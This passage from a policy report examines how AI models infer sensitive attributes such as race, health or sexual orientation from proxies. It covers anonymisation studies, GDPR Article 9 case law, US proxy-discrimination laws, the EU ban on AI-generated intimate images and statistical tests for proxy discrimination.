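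They also reduced correct guesses to between 0% and 7% on several open-weight models without changing the post itself. Their software added a string of text that made the models refuse to answer. This protects the writer only from models that respond to the string, and a person can still read the clues in the post.

In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several tools on two similar collections. Their own tool identifies what a post is meant to communicate, then removes only the personal details that aren't needed for that purpose. In the table, a meaning score of 1 would indicate no loss of meaning.

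| Method | Correct guesses, first collection | Meaning kept | Correct guesses, second collection | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 65.0% | 1.00 | 60.7% | 1.00 |
| Masking names, places and similar details | 41.1% | 0.79 | 49.9% | 0.73 |
| Paraphrasing | 61.4% | 0.94 | 57.9% | 0.85 |
| Earlier guess-and-edit loop | 36.5% | 0.83 | 33.4% | 0.85 |
| Shen and colleagues | 35.3% | 0.96 | 41.0% | 0.98 |

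Paraphrasing gave almost no protection, because a clue usually survives a change of wording. Shen and colleagues' tool kept the most meaning, but on the second collection it also left more information than the earlier loop did. After the tool rewrote the posts, the attacker still guessed gender correctly for 73% of the first collection and 78% of the second. On the first collection, the attacker's accuracy on income rose slightly, from 73.6% with the original posts to 74.5%.

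The attackers in both papers were language models asked to guess writers' attributes from rewritten posts. They had not been trained on rewritten posts labeled with those attributes. Such training is the kind of attack that exposed the weakness of adversarial training. A firm that collected enough labeled posts could train a model this way, and the model might find patterns in the editing itself. Shen and colleagues state that their method offers no formal guarantee against the worst case.

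### When people rewrite their own messages

Most people do not use anonymisation tools on their messages, but they could try to leave out revealing details themselves. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 Americans to do this with short invented comments that each revealed one of eight attributes. Before being told which attribute a comment revealed, participants recognised it 48% of the time, while random answers would have been right 40% of the time. They noticed clues to location most often and clues to occupation least often, in 21% of cases.

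The researchers then named the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a language model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given the same task, succeeded with 50% of comments. Rescriber, a tool for removing personal details from messages to chatbots, succeeded with 24% of comments when it replaced the details with placeholders and 12% when it used more general words. These two figures exclude the 22% of comments in which Rescriber found nothing to remove.

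Many participants changed the wrong words. One comment began "MBA felt right", which revealed the writer's education. One participant deleted "career-wise" but left "MBA", while another hid the writer's education by changing "MBA" to "getting my degree". Some participants did better than ChatGPT. A comment about a royal ghost in Munich's Residenz palace revealed the writer's location. ChatGPT changed the palace's name to "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the attacker still inferred Munich. A participant prevented this inference by writing about an executed man at a "local ghost story spot".

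The researchers examined 124 of the rewrites more closely. Participants had paraphrased in 60% of them, but only 37% of the paraphrased versions worked. Replacing a detail with something more general worked in 67% of cases, and deleting it worked in 63%. These percentages are useful only for comparing strategies, because the researchers chose roughly equal numbers of successes and failures where they could. Participants were also editing other people's comments. They might take more care with their own, but they might not notice that a word they use every day is unusual elsewhere.

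### When the attribute is tied to the target

When an attribute is associated with the outcome a model is supposed to predict, hiding the attribute conflicts with predicting the outcome, and better software can't solve that problem. He and colleagues studied this conflict using 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They imagined a hospital that shares representations of its X-rays so that others can train models to detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, since a tube reveals past treatment. Doctors use chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs, and the lung had collapsed in 88% of the images with a tube and in 11% of those without one.

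Suppose a model gives each image a score for a collapsed lung. Let the average score be μ₁ for images with a collapsed lung and μ₀ for the others, whether or not there is a tube. The score then reveals nothing about the tube beyond what the diagnosis reveals. The difference between the average score of images with a tube and that of images without one is

(0.88 − 0.11)(μ₁ − μ₀) = 0.77(μ₁ − μ₀)

LEACE forces this difference to be zero for every linear score. Either μ₁ then equals μ₀, and the score no longer detects collapsed lungs on average, or patients with the same diagnosis get different scores depending on whether they have a tube. In the second case, the score still contains information about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

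In practice LEACE did both. He and colleagues compared it with a version that removes only the differences between people with the same diagnosis. Their attacker knew the diagnosis and had trained on labelled representations of other patients, using either logistic regression or a small neural network. The table gives AUCs.

| Prediction | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
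| Collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among people with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

With LEACE, the linear model became much worse at detecting collapsed lungs, especially in patients with a tube. The neural network lost little accuracy, which again suggests that LEACE mostly prevents linear models from using the erased information. Erasure within each diagnosis gave about the same protection against the attacker with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

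A routine audit could have missed the remaining leak. An attacker who saw only the LEACE representations predicted chest tubes with an AUC of 0.804, while the true diagnosis alone would give 0.886. An auditor who compared these figures might conclude that the representations revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis. The leak appears only when the attacker knows the diagnosis and compares patients who share it.

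Removal reduces performance more when the association is stronger. In the celebrity photographs, most pairs of attributes were weakly associated, and the main part of the loss from LEACE averaged 0.011 to 0.014 of AUC for linear models. In the third of pairs with the strongest association, it was 0.031 to 0.039. Elazar and Goldberg found a similar loss when they made race predictive of sentiment, with 80% of positive tweets from one group and 80% of negative tweets from the other. With five adversaries, accuracy at predicting sentiment fell from 79.5% to 71.5%, and the attacker still recovered race 58.6% of the time.

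Erasure within each diagnosis suits the hospital because the people who receive its data are allowed to know the diagnosis, including whatever it reveals about treatment. A bank doing the equivalent would remove differences between groups only among people who repay and among people who default. In the original loan example, a model that predicted default well would still rate minority applicants as riskier on average. Lawmakers who banned the use of race to prevent that difference would have to accept less accurate predictions.

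## Laws that forbid the inference or the result

If firms can't delete every proxy, lawmakers can regulate what firms infer from the inputs or do with them, rather than the inputs themselves. A supermarket that works out from shopping records which customers are pregnant would then face the same rules as one that asked them. European data protection law comes close to this, and several American states have statutes that address inferences or proxies. The EU's newest AI ban instead covers a result, by prohibiting systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

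### Sensitive data under the GDPR

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing data "revealing" someone's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The ban also covers data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify a person. Processing includes almost anything a firm does with data, even storing it.

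The prohibition has exceptions, such as explicit consent. But a firm cannot rely solely on its "legitimate interests," a common justification for processing other personal data.

The EU's Court of Justice has extended Article 9 to data that reveals these facts only indirectly. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required some officials to declare their interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, for publication online. The declarations did not mention sexual orientation, but a partner's name usually shows the partner's sex. The Court held that Article 9 covers data that can reveal sexual orientation through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

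In case C-252/21 (2023), Meta had linked users' Facebook accounts to records of their visits to other websites and apps. The Court held that such records fall under Article 9 if they reveal a sensitive fact, whether or not the fact is correct and whether or not the company wanted to know it. If a company collects a mixed set of data and cannot separate the items when collecting them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. The Court left the German courts to decide whether Meta's data revealed such facts.

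Case C-21/23 (2024) concerned a pharmacy that sold medicines through Amazon. The medicines did not require a prescription, and a customer might have been buying them for a relative, so the advocate general, who advises the Court, considered the link to the customer's health too uncertain for the orders to count as health data. The Court held that the orders were health data even though the medicines were only probably for the customer.

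Under these rulings, the supermarket needs an exception such as explicit consent before it assigns customers a pregnancy score, even if it uses only their purchases of lotion and vitamins. The rulings also protect people whom the AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation does not, such as users whose political opinions a platform infers from what they post and follow. They do little for the call-centre employee whose employer detects anger in written messages, because Article 9 does not list emotions, though it would cover an inference of depression from the same messages as health data.

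### The fine for sharing who used Grindr

On 2 October 2026, Norway's data protection authority, which applies the GDPR although Norway is not in the EU, applied Article 9 to an inference from the use of the dating app Grindr. It fined Xandr, an advertising technology company that Microsoft now owns, for its part in the automatic auctions that decide which adverts appear in the app.

According to the European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing*, Xandr processed at least people's advertising IDs, their IP addresses and the fact that they used Grindr. Grindr is for gay, bi, trans and queer people, so the Norwegian data protection authority treated use of the app as data concerning sexual orientation. Xandr relied on consent that Grindr had collected, but that consent was invalid. The authority held that each company had to check for itself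 that the consent was valid and covered its own use of the data.

The fine was 92 million Norwegian kroner, about €8.5 million. Rijo (2026) reports in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows* that the complaint reached the authority in January 2020, so the decision took nearly seven years. The investigation covered conduct up to April 2020. The authority found that Xandr had deleted records while it knew it was under investigation. Xandr can still appeal.

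The case shows that regulators can enforce Article 9 against a company that was never told anyone's sexual orientation. But Grindr is an unusually obvious proxy, so the decision is a much weaker guide to how an authority would treat a profile built from hundreds of weak signals, such as the Facebook Likes that Kosinski and colleagues studied.

### When ordinary data becomes sensitive

Several purchases together can reveal a lot even when each reveals very little, as in the earlier example of eight weak signals. Suppose that 1% of a supermarket's customers are pregnant. A customer who buys unscented lotion might have a 3% chance of being pregnant, and one who also buys folic acid and cotton wool might have a 65% chance.

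The supermarket has the same purchase records whether or not it calculates this score. If Article 9 applies whenever someone could deduce a sensitive fact, it covers the records as soon as the supermarket stores them. It would also cover many phone logs, location records and forum posts, since researchers have inferred health or religion from all of these. As models improve, Article 9 would cover more data, even if the data itself didn't change.

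Such a broad rule would be hard to comply with. A shop might have to ask for explicit consent to keep an ordinary sales record linked to a customer's name, and customers who saw the request everywhere would probably stop reading it. Regulators could not pursue every shop, so enforcement would depend on which cases they chose.

One way to narrow the rule is to apply it only when a firm draws the sensitive conclusion or intends to. That would distinguish the supermarket with a pregnancy score from one that only keeps receipts. But it fits poorly with C-252/21, where the Court said the company's aim did not matter. Another way is to require a minimum probability, but the Court has not set one. Choosing one is also hard, because a 20% chance of being gay may be too low to interest an advertiser but high enough to endanger someone in a hostile country.

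The Court's requirement that the data actually reveal the fact gives national judges some discretion. They could decide that a receipt for lotion does not reveal it, but that a long purchase history held by a firm that profiles its customers does. This would be more workable than treating every possible inference alike, though firms would be less certain about which data they may keep.

### The attempt to narrow Article 9

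In November 2025 the European Commission was preparing the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A leaked draft would have limited much of Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact about a particular person. A partner's name or an order for hay fever tablets would probably no longer have been covered. The supermarket's pregnancy score would have been a less clear case, because the purchases reveal pregnancy only indirectly but the score reveals it almost directly.

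The Commission removed the change before publishing the proposal. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reports that Anu Talus, who chaired the board of European data protection authorities, was "quite relieved".

The rest of the GDPR reform is unfinished. The Council, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had proposed to narrow. Negotiations on a final text must wait until the European Parliament agrees on its own position, and GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments from its members. Article 9 and the Court's broad reading of it therefore still apply.

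The Council's position includes new rules on sensitive data in AI training. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) describes the May 2026 version, which would create an exception for sensitive data that is "incidental and residual". A developer would have to try to avoid collecting such data, and would have to erase any it found. If erasure was impossible or would take disproportionate effort, for instance because a model had memorised the data, the developer would have to protect it against further use, inference or disclosure. The exception would not cover what users type into a finished system.

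Barczentewicz, who thinks regulators have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything", supports the exception because anyone who collects text from across the web will collect some sensitive facts. The digital rights organisation EDRi opposes it. Its *Assessment of the first draft*, which analyses an earlier version, objects that sensitive data could still remain in AI systems.

Erasing sensitive data from a training set would also do little to stop inference. Even if a developer deleted every statement that someone has diabetes, the model could still learn from other text that a beeping sensor and a carton of juice suggest it. The duty to protect data against inference might help with facts about people in the training set, but it would not obviously cover cases where a user later pastes in a stranger's post and asks about the stranger's health.

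The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act, expanding who may process sensitive data to check for bias. Previously, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI. It applies only where the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.

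Without such a permission, Article 9 could prevent firms from checking their results for differences between racial groups. But Article 4a does not require anyone in the newly added groups to check. Firms that use it must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends, and may not give other parties access to it. These conditions protect the people in the data, but they could make it harder for independent researchers to repeat a test.

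### American laws that name inferences or proxies

Five laws in four American states illustrate different ways of writing such a rule.

| Law | Key words | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) | "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data" | Most provisions applied from March 2024, or June 2024 for small businesses |
| Illinois's law on AI in employment (2024) | "to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes" | January 2026 |
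| California's employment regulations (2025) | "closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act" | October 2025 |
| Colorado's insurance law (2021) | "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice" | In force, with detailed rules that began with life insurers in 2023 |
| Colorado's AI Act (2024) | "unlawful differential treatment or impact" | Postponed from February to June 2026, with further changes under discussion |

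Washington's act comes closest to a rule on inference. Its definition of consumer health data includes information that a company derives from nonhealth information, for example by algorithms or machine learning, and uses to associate a consumer with a health condition. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer that assigned its customers a pregnancy prediction score based on their purchases.

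The supermarket would therefore need consent to create the score, unless the score was necessary for something the customer had asked for. It would not need consent to keep receipts for lotion, because the definition covers information only when the company uses it to make the connection. This avoids the main difficulty with Article 9. However, a regulator has to show what the company did with the data, which is harder than showing that the company had it.

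The act is also narrower in that it doesn't cover inferences about religion or politics and excludes people acting as employees. But consumers can sue under it, not just the attorney general. In February 2025 a customer sued Amazon in what was widely reported as the first such case, alleging that Amazon's code in other companies' apps had collected location data that could reveal visits to health services.

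Illinois's law makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI in hiring and other employment decisions if doing so "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination". It separately forbids using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. Suppose a hiring model marks down applicants from several mostly Black zip codes because few past employees lived there. The employer could violate the first rule even if nobody can explain how the model works, because that rule depends on the effect of using it.

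The second rule is harder to apply, because the law does not explain what counts as using a zip code "as a proxy". An employer might say that the model uses zip codes to estimate commuting time. Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, an auditor would ask whether zip codes help the model at least partly because of their link to race. To answer that, the auditor would need data on applicants' race and employees' performance. The employer could also replace zip codes with the name of each applicant's secondary school, which might carry much of the same information. Only the rule on effects would then apply.

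California's regulations define a proxy as any characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected one. Mandarin on a résumé might qualify because of its link to Chinese ancestry, whatever the employer's reason for considering it. Membership in a robotics club might not qualify, because it is much weaker evidence of gender. The résumés in Tan and colleagues' study revealed gender little by little through several details, and a rule that covered only close correlations would miss some of those details.

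The regulations avoid this gap because they also forbid using an automated system that discriminates, whichever features it uses. An employer may still defend a practice, for example by showing that the job requires it. Evidence that the employer tested for bias, or failed to, is relevant to both a claim and a defence. The regulations also include a warning that software analysing an applicant's tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate, but they do not ban those inputs.

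Colorado's insurance law covers data from outside the usual insurance process, such as credit scores, shopping habits and social media activity. An insurer violates the law if such data correlates with race, sex or another listed characteristic, produces a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, and the outcome exceeds what the link to insurance risk can reasonably justify. If shopping data raised the average price for one group by 12% but that group's claims were only 5% higher, the insurer would struggle to justify the other 7 percentage points. If claims were also 12% higher, the price would probably be lawful, even if the data predicted claims only because it revealed the group.

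The law therefore restricts results more than it restricts proxies. An insurer could legally infer someone's race from shopping data, as long as its prices matched risk closely enough. The insurance commissioner enforces the law and has required insurers to set up oversight of these models. The requirements applied first to life insurers, then to car and health insurers from October 2025.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would apply more widely, to decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important services. It would require developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to protect people from *algorithmic discrimination*, which it defines by unlawful treatment or impact, not by input. So a lender that left race out of its model would still have to look at the results. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

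Colorado lawmakers could not agree on how to change the 2024 act, so they postponed it to 30 June 2026 and planned to take it up again before then. The 2024 wording is a useful example of a rule about results, but companies in Colorado may face different requirements in late 2026.

The act also drew an objection from President Trump, who warned in a December 2025 executive order that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Accuracy and equal results can conflict, as in Coots and colleagues' simulation, where more accurate predictions lowered approvals of Black applicants. But the act covers only unlawful differences, so it does not require equal results in every case.

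Most of these laws are too new to judge by their enforcement. The Illinois law had applied for only 11 months by December 2026, and a complaint about a hiring decision usually takes longer. Job applicants also can't easily complain about an inference they don't know an employer has made.

### The EU's ban on AI-generated intimate images

Early in 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social media platform X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not address such images. The Council and the Parliament each added a ban to their positions in March. The Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

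Article 5(1)(ba) prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos, audio or similar material depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depicting that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, with no exception for consent.

Neither provision mentions the system's inputs. A ban on inputs would not work, because a user needs only an ordinary photograph of someone in clothes. The model can learn what bodies look like from lawful pictures and combine that with the person's face. The resulting image does not show what the person looks like undressed, but its accuracy is irrelevant. According to the regulation's preamble, an image can count as realistic even if it doesn't match the person's actual appearance.

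Most large image generators could produce such images if their developers took no precautions, so a ban on the capability itself would remove many useful products. The regulation therefore limits when a supplier breaks the law. A supplier may not offer a system in the EU if producing the banned material is its intended purpose. If it is not the purpose, the supplier breaks the law only if both of these conditions hold:

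- The banned material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that does not require significant technical changes to the system.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and correct misuse.

An organisation that uses a system breaks the law only if it uses the system for the purpose of producing the banned material. The table shows how these rules apply to images of adults who have not consented.

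| Case | Supplier | Organisation using the system |
|---|---|---|
| An app sold for undressing people in photographs | Banned | Banned |
| A general image generator that does this on request and has no safeguards | Banned | Banned for this purpose, but lawful for landscapes |
| A general image generator with adequate safeguards, which the user gets around | Lawful if the supplier corrects known misuse | Banned |
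| An intimate image that the user did not intend to make | Depends on how foreseeable it was and on the safeguards | Lawful |

The last column does not cover a teenager at home who makes an image of a classmate, because the AI Act imposes no user duties on people acting for purely personal reasons. Criminal law may apply to the teenager, and the AI Act can still apply to whoever supplied the app.

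### Which safeguards are enough

The preamble lists measures that suppliers could take. They can remove sexual images from the training data, train the model to refuse requests, block certain prompts, check each image before the user sees it, and let people report abuse. Removing training images and blocking prompts both restrict inputs, but the regulation requires neither, and suppliers may choose other measures instead. They may have to combine several, since a model trained without nude photographs might still learn enough from paintings or medical pictures to generate sexual images.

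The regulation does not set a maximum failure rate. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the banned material, but the preamble also accepts measures that sufficiently reduce the likelihood of producing it, if they match the state of the art. If users tried a million times to make such images, a filter that stopped 99.9% of the attempts would still let through 1,000 images. A regulator could reasonably call that filter reliable because of its low failure rate, or inadequate because of the harm from those images.

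The standard will also change with technology. A filter that was adequate in 2026 may no longer be adequate once better ones exist or users learn to evade it. Suppliers therefore have a reason to keep improving their safeguards, which they would not have under a fixed list of banned inputs.

The rule is harder to apply to models that people can download. A supplier that runs a model on its own website can block an abusive user or fix a weakness, but it has little control over copies on other people's computers. According to the preamble, corrective measures must be reasonable given how the supplier released the system, including as open source. If someone has to make significant technical changes to a downloaded model before it produces the banned images, the original supplier is not responsible under the second test. Anyone who makes those changes and offers the result as a service in the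 EU may be responsible.

### Images outside the ban

A ban on a result also has boundaries, and people can look for substitutes just outside them. The preamble excludes cartoons, pictures of people who can't be identified, and partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity. A tool that shows a colleague in underwear is therefore generally outside the ban, even if its users want to humiliate that person. Data protection law or national law on the use of someone's image may still apply.

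The ban covers images, video, audio and "similar material", so it probably does not cover a written sexual story about a named person. It therefore depends partly on the form of the output, unlike the ban on inferring emotions at work, which the Commission reads as depending on the type of data that goes into a system.

Some of these limits have good reasons. The ban excludes material that doesn't depict identifiable people, and could otherwise cover much artistic and medical work. The ban on child abuse material also allows for defences in national law, so that police can investigate crimes and developers can test whether their safeguards work. A developer could test the ban on intimate images with photographs of adults who have consented.

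### Enforcement in the first days

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). National authorities can also remove a product from the EU market.

Who enforces the ban depends on how the company built the system. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, is solely responsible for systems based on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, so it would probably handle a case like Grok on X. A national authority would normally handle a small website that uses another company's model to undress people in images.

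In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Belgium had chosen a likely regulator and set aside money, but its parliament had not yet approved the necessary law or scheduled a vote.

Benton (2026) reports in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that, when the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading on their platforms. App stores and advertising networks can cut off many apps at once, whereas if an authority pursues each app separately, the owner of a banned app may open another under a new name.

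A day later, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but these sites are the easiest cases to detect, because they advertise the prohibited result and anyone can check what they do.

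## Enforcing capability-based rules, and the case for input bans

A regulator can spot a nudification website much more easily than it can find out whether a bank's model infers race or a call centre's software infers anger. The evidence a regulator needs depends on how lawmakers wrote the rule.

### Checking inputs, inferences and results

An inspector can check compliance with an input ban by comparing the law with the list of data that enters the system. To check that the list is accurate, the inspector can change only the banned item. For example, if changing the race field changes an applicant's score, the model uses race.

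A ban on an inference is easiest to enforce when a product's maker advertises the inference. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the Act defines a system's intended purpose by the supplier's instructions, sales material and technical documents. A brochure that promises to reveal which employees are frustrated is therefore evidence against the seller. Without a brochure, an inspector can give the software two messages that make the same complaint, one calmly and one angrily, and compare the scores. But if a manager pastes an employee's email into a general chatbot and asks whether the writer is angry, the chat log may be the only evidence.

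If the law allows the inference but forbids some uses of it, an inspector has to find out who saw the score and what they decided afterwards. A manager who dismissed someone because of a score can usually give another reason.

An outcome test avoids these questions about what the software inferred or what the manager was thinking. The regulator either runs the system on people whose group membership it knows or collects past decisions, and then compares outcomes across groups. It then has to decide which differences are unlawful.

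### Why a ban on the ability itself would catch too much

GPT-4 could guess Reddit users' sex, location and age from their comments, though nobody built it to profile them. A law against any system *able* to infer an employee's emotions would likewise cover almost every chatbot and email assistant on the market. Suppliers could hardly comply by removing the ability, because a model needs to recognise anger to write a good reply to an angry customer.

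A workable rule therefore has to cover use, which can mean what a supplier sells the system for, what someone asks it to do, or what they decide with the answer. The EU took this approach in its ban on AI-generated intimate images. According to its preamble, the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. The disadvantage of regulating use is that employers far outnumber suppliers of AI models, and most of what employers ask a model to do is harmless.

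### Three tests on one loan model

In US employment cases on *disparate impact*, a worker must first show that a neutral practice harms a protected group disproportionately. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity. The worker can still win by showing that a less harmful practice would have served the employer equally well.

Scholars have proposed several ways to turn this reasoning into statistics, and these measures can give different results even for a very simple loan model. Suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 belong to the minority. As before, 20% of minority applicants and 10% of the others would default, and within each group the default rate is the same wherever applicants live. The bank can reject either everyone in the north or everyone who missed a bill last year. Among both minority and other applicants, half of those who would default missed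 a bill, as did a tenth of those who would repay.

| Applicants | Rejected by postcode | Rejected for a missed bill |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minority applicants who would default | 32 | 20 |
| 160 minority applicants who would repay | 128 | 16 |
| 80 others who would default | 4 | 40 |
| 720 others who would repay | 36 | 72 |

Gillis argues that regulators should compare outcomes, because they can no longer rule out that a model uses race indirectly. The postcode rule rejects 80% of minority applicants and 5% of the others, a gap of 75 percentage points. The missed-bill rule rejects 18% and 14%, a gap of 4 points. Whether 4 points is acceptable depends on whom the regulator compares. Among people who would repay, the missed-bill rule rejects 10% of each group, while the postcode rule still has a gap of 75 points.

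In *Algorithmic Accountability*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues propose applying an *Input Accountability Test* to each feature. The test follows the reasoning of *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 case about a prison that set a minimum height and weight for guards because it wanted them to be strong. The Supreme Court accepted that strength could matter for the job. But height and weight are imprecise measures of strength, and relying on them excluded women who were strong enough.

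The test starts with a *target*, the quality that the firm may legitimately look for. It then splits the feature into a part that the target explains and a remainder:

feature = α × target + ε

If the remainder ε correlates with the protected attribute, the firm must drop the feature. In the loan example, where the target is repayment, 30% of all applicants who would default and 18.6% of all who would repay live in the north. Subtracting these averages leaves a remainder that has a correlation of 0.74 with minority membership, so the postcode fails the test. A missed bill passes because it is equally common in both groups among people with the same repayment outcome.

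The postcode would also fail the Input Accountability Test if northerners defaulted more often because a factory had closed. Among applicants who would repay, about 79% of minority applicants and 5% of the others would live in the north, so the rule would still mostly penalise reliable minority borrowers. Prince and Schwarcz would not call this proxy discrimination. The test is stricter than their definition, and would push the bank to ask applicants whether they had lost a job.

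In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) proposes measuring a model's total *proxy power* and, when two models are equally accurate, preferring the one with less. One of Fagan's measures uses R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains. If adding race to a loan model raises R² from 65% to 70%, the model's proxy power is 5%. Fagan suggests that lawmakers might eventually cap proxy power at about that level, and a firm whose model was below the cap could stop looking for a better one.

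This measure gives the wrong answer in the loan example. The postcode explains 0.9% of the variation in defaults, and adding group membership raises this to 1.5%. A missed bill explains 13.4%, and adding group membership raises this to 14.5%. Both rules are far below the cap, and the postcode appears to have less proxy power than the missed bill, because the postcode already contains most of the information about group membership and adding membership changes little. If the whole minority lived in the north and nobody else did, the postcode would be a perfect substitute for group membership, but its proxy power would be zero.

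| Test | Rejecting the north | Rejecting people who missed a bill |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in rejections, all applicants | 75 points | 4 points |
| Gap in rejections, people who would repay | 75 points | None |
| Input Accountability Test | Fails | Passes |
| Rise in R² when group membership is added, with a cap of 5 points | 0.7 points, passes | 1.1 points, passes |

Fagan warns that R² can mislead, especially when models have few variables, and also describes a measure that multiplies each feature's correlation with race by its importance in the model. On that measure the two rules score almost the same, 0.64% for the postcode and 0.60% for the missed bill. The older test of a feature's coefficient works better here. When the bank adds group membership to the model, the coefficient on the postcode falls to zero, while the one on missed bills falls only from 33.5 points to 33.1.

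### Where the tests go wrong

The example assumes that the bank knows who would have repaid. A real bank knows this only for people it lent to, and its past lending choices can distort the data. Bartlett and colleagues imagine a loan officer who approves people in low-paid jobs only if they are well dressed. If those people repay, a model given data on their jobs but not their clothes will rate the jobs themselves as safe.

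The target can also be biased. The insurer UnitedHealth had an algorithm that measured how ill patients were by the cost of their care. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated them as healthier. The Input Accountability Test could miss this if an auditor used cost as the target, so Bartlett and colleagues recommend repeating the test with other measures. The standard can also be too high. If a prison needs guards with a strength of 60 but demands 80, even a perfect strength test will exclude women who could do the job.

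The test depends on whether a correlation is statistically significant, which makes it stricter for large firms. A correlation of 0.01 is too small to matter in most decisions, but it would be significant in a data set of 100,000 loans, though not in one of 1,000. A large bank could therefore fail the test on a feature that a small bank may keep. Bartlett and colleagues discuss adjusting the threshold to the size of the data set.

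Results also depend on who applies, so a regulator that tested the postcode rule on a national sample could miss the harm it does in one segregated city.

It is also unclear who should look for a better model. Fagan would leave the search to plaintiffs, if they can get data for testing, because a bank has little reason to search hard for evidence against itself. But an applicant refused a small loan is unlikely to pay a statistician to look for one.

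### Data for testing

All of these tests require knowing who belongs to which group. American mortgage lenders must collect data on race, but most other lenders are not required to, so auditors often have to estimate race.

Article 4a of the EU's AI Act, which lets firms process sensitive data to check for bias, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. EU data protection bodies recommended in January that this processing stay limited to what is strictly necessary, the National Law Review reports, and the final text keeps that condition.

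A European bank that relies on Article 4a to check its loan model for ethnic bias must record why other data would not be enough, store the sensitive data under pseudonyms and limit its reuse. Because it must delete the data after correcting the bias, it may have to collect a new set to test next year's model. Some customers will refuse to state their ethnicity, and those who answer may not be typical.

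A bank can check for differences by sex or age without relying on Article 4a, because neither is a "special category" of data under EU law. The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but the Portuguese law firm VdA notes that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 4a mainly helps firms that choose to test.

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by keeping its own file of test applicants with known attributes and running each bank's model on it. The banks would not have to record anyone's ethnicity, and the regulator could compare their models on the same applicants. The regulator would have to keep the file secret, or banks could adjust their models to pass.

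### The US retreat from disparate impact

A regulator can act on a measured gap in rejections only if the gap is legally relevant. In the United States, the legal basis differs between fields. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in employment in 1971, and Congress later wrote them into the employment statute. The Court accepted them for housing in 2015. For credit outside housing, the clearest statement was in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and had referred to an "effects test" since 1977.

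On 23 April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, as described in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which opposes the policy. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, published a rule that deleted the effects test and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for one. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* says that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

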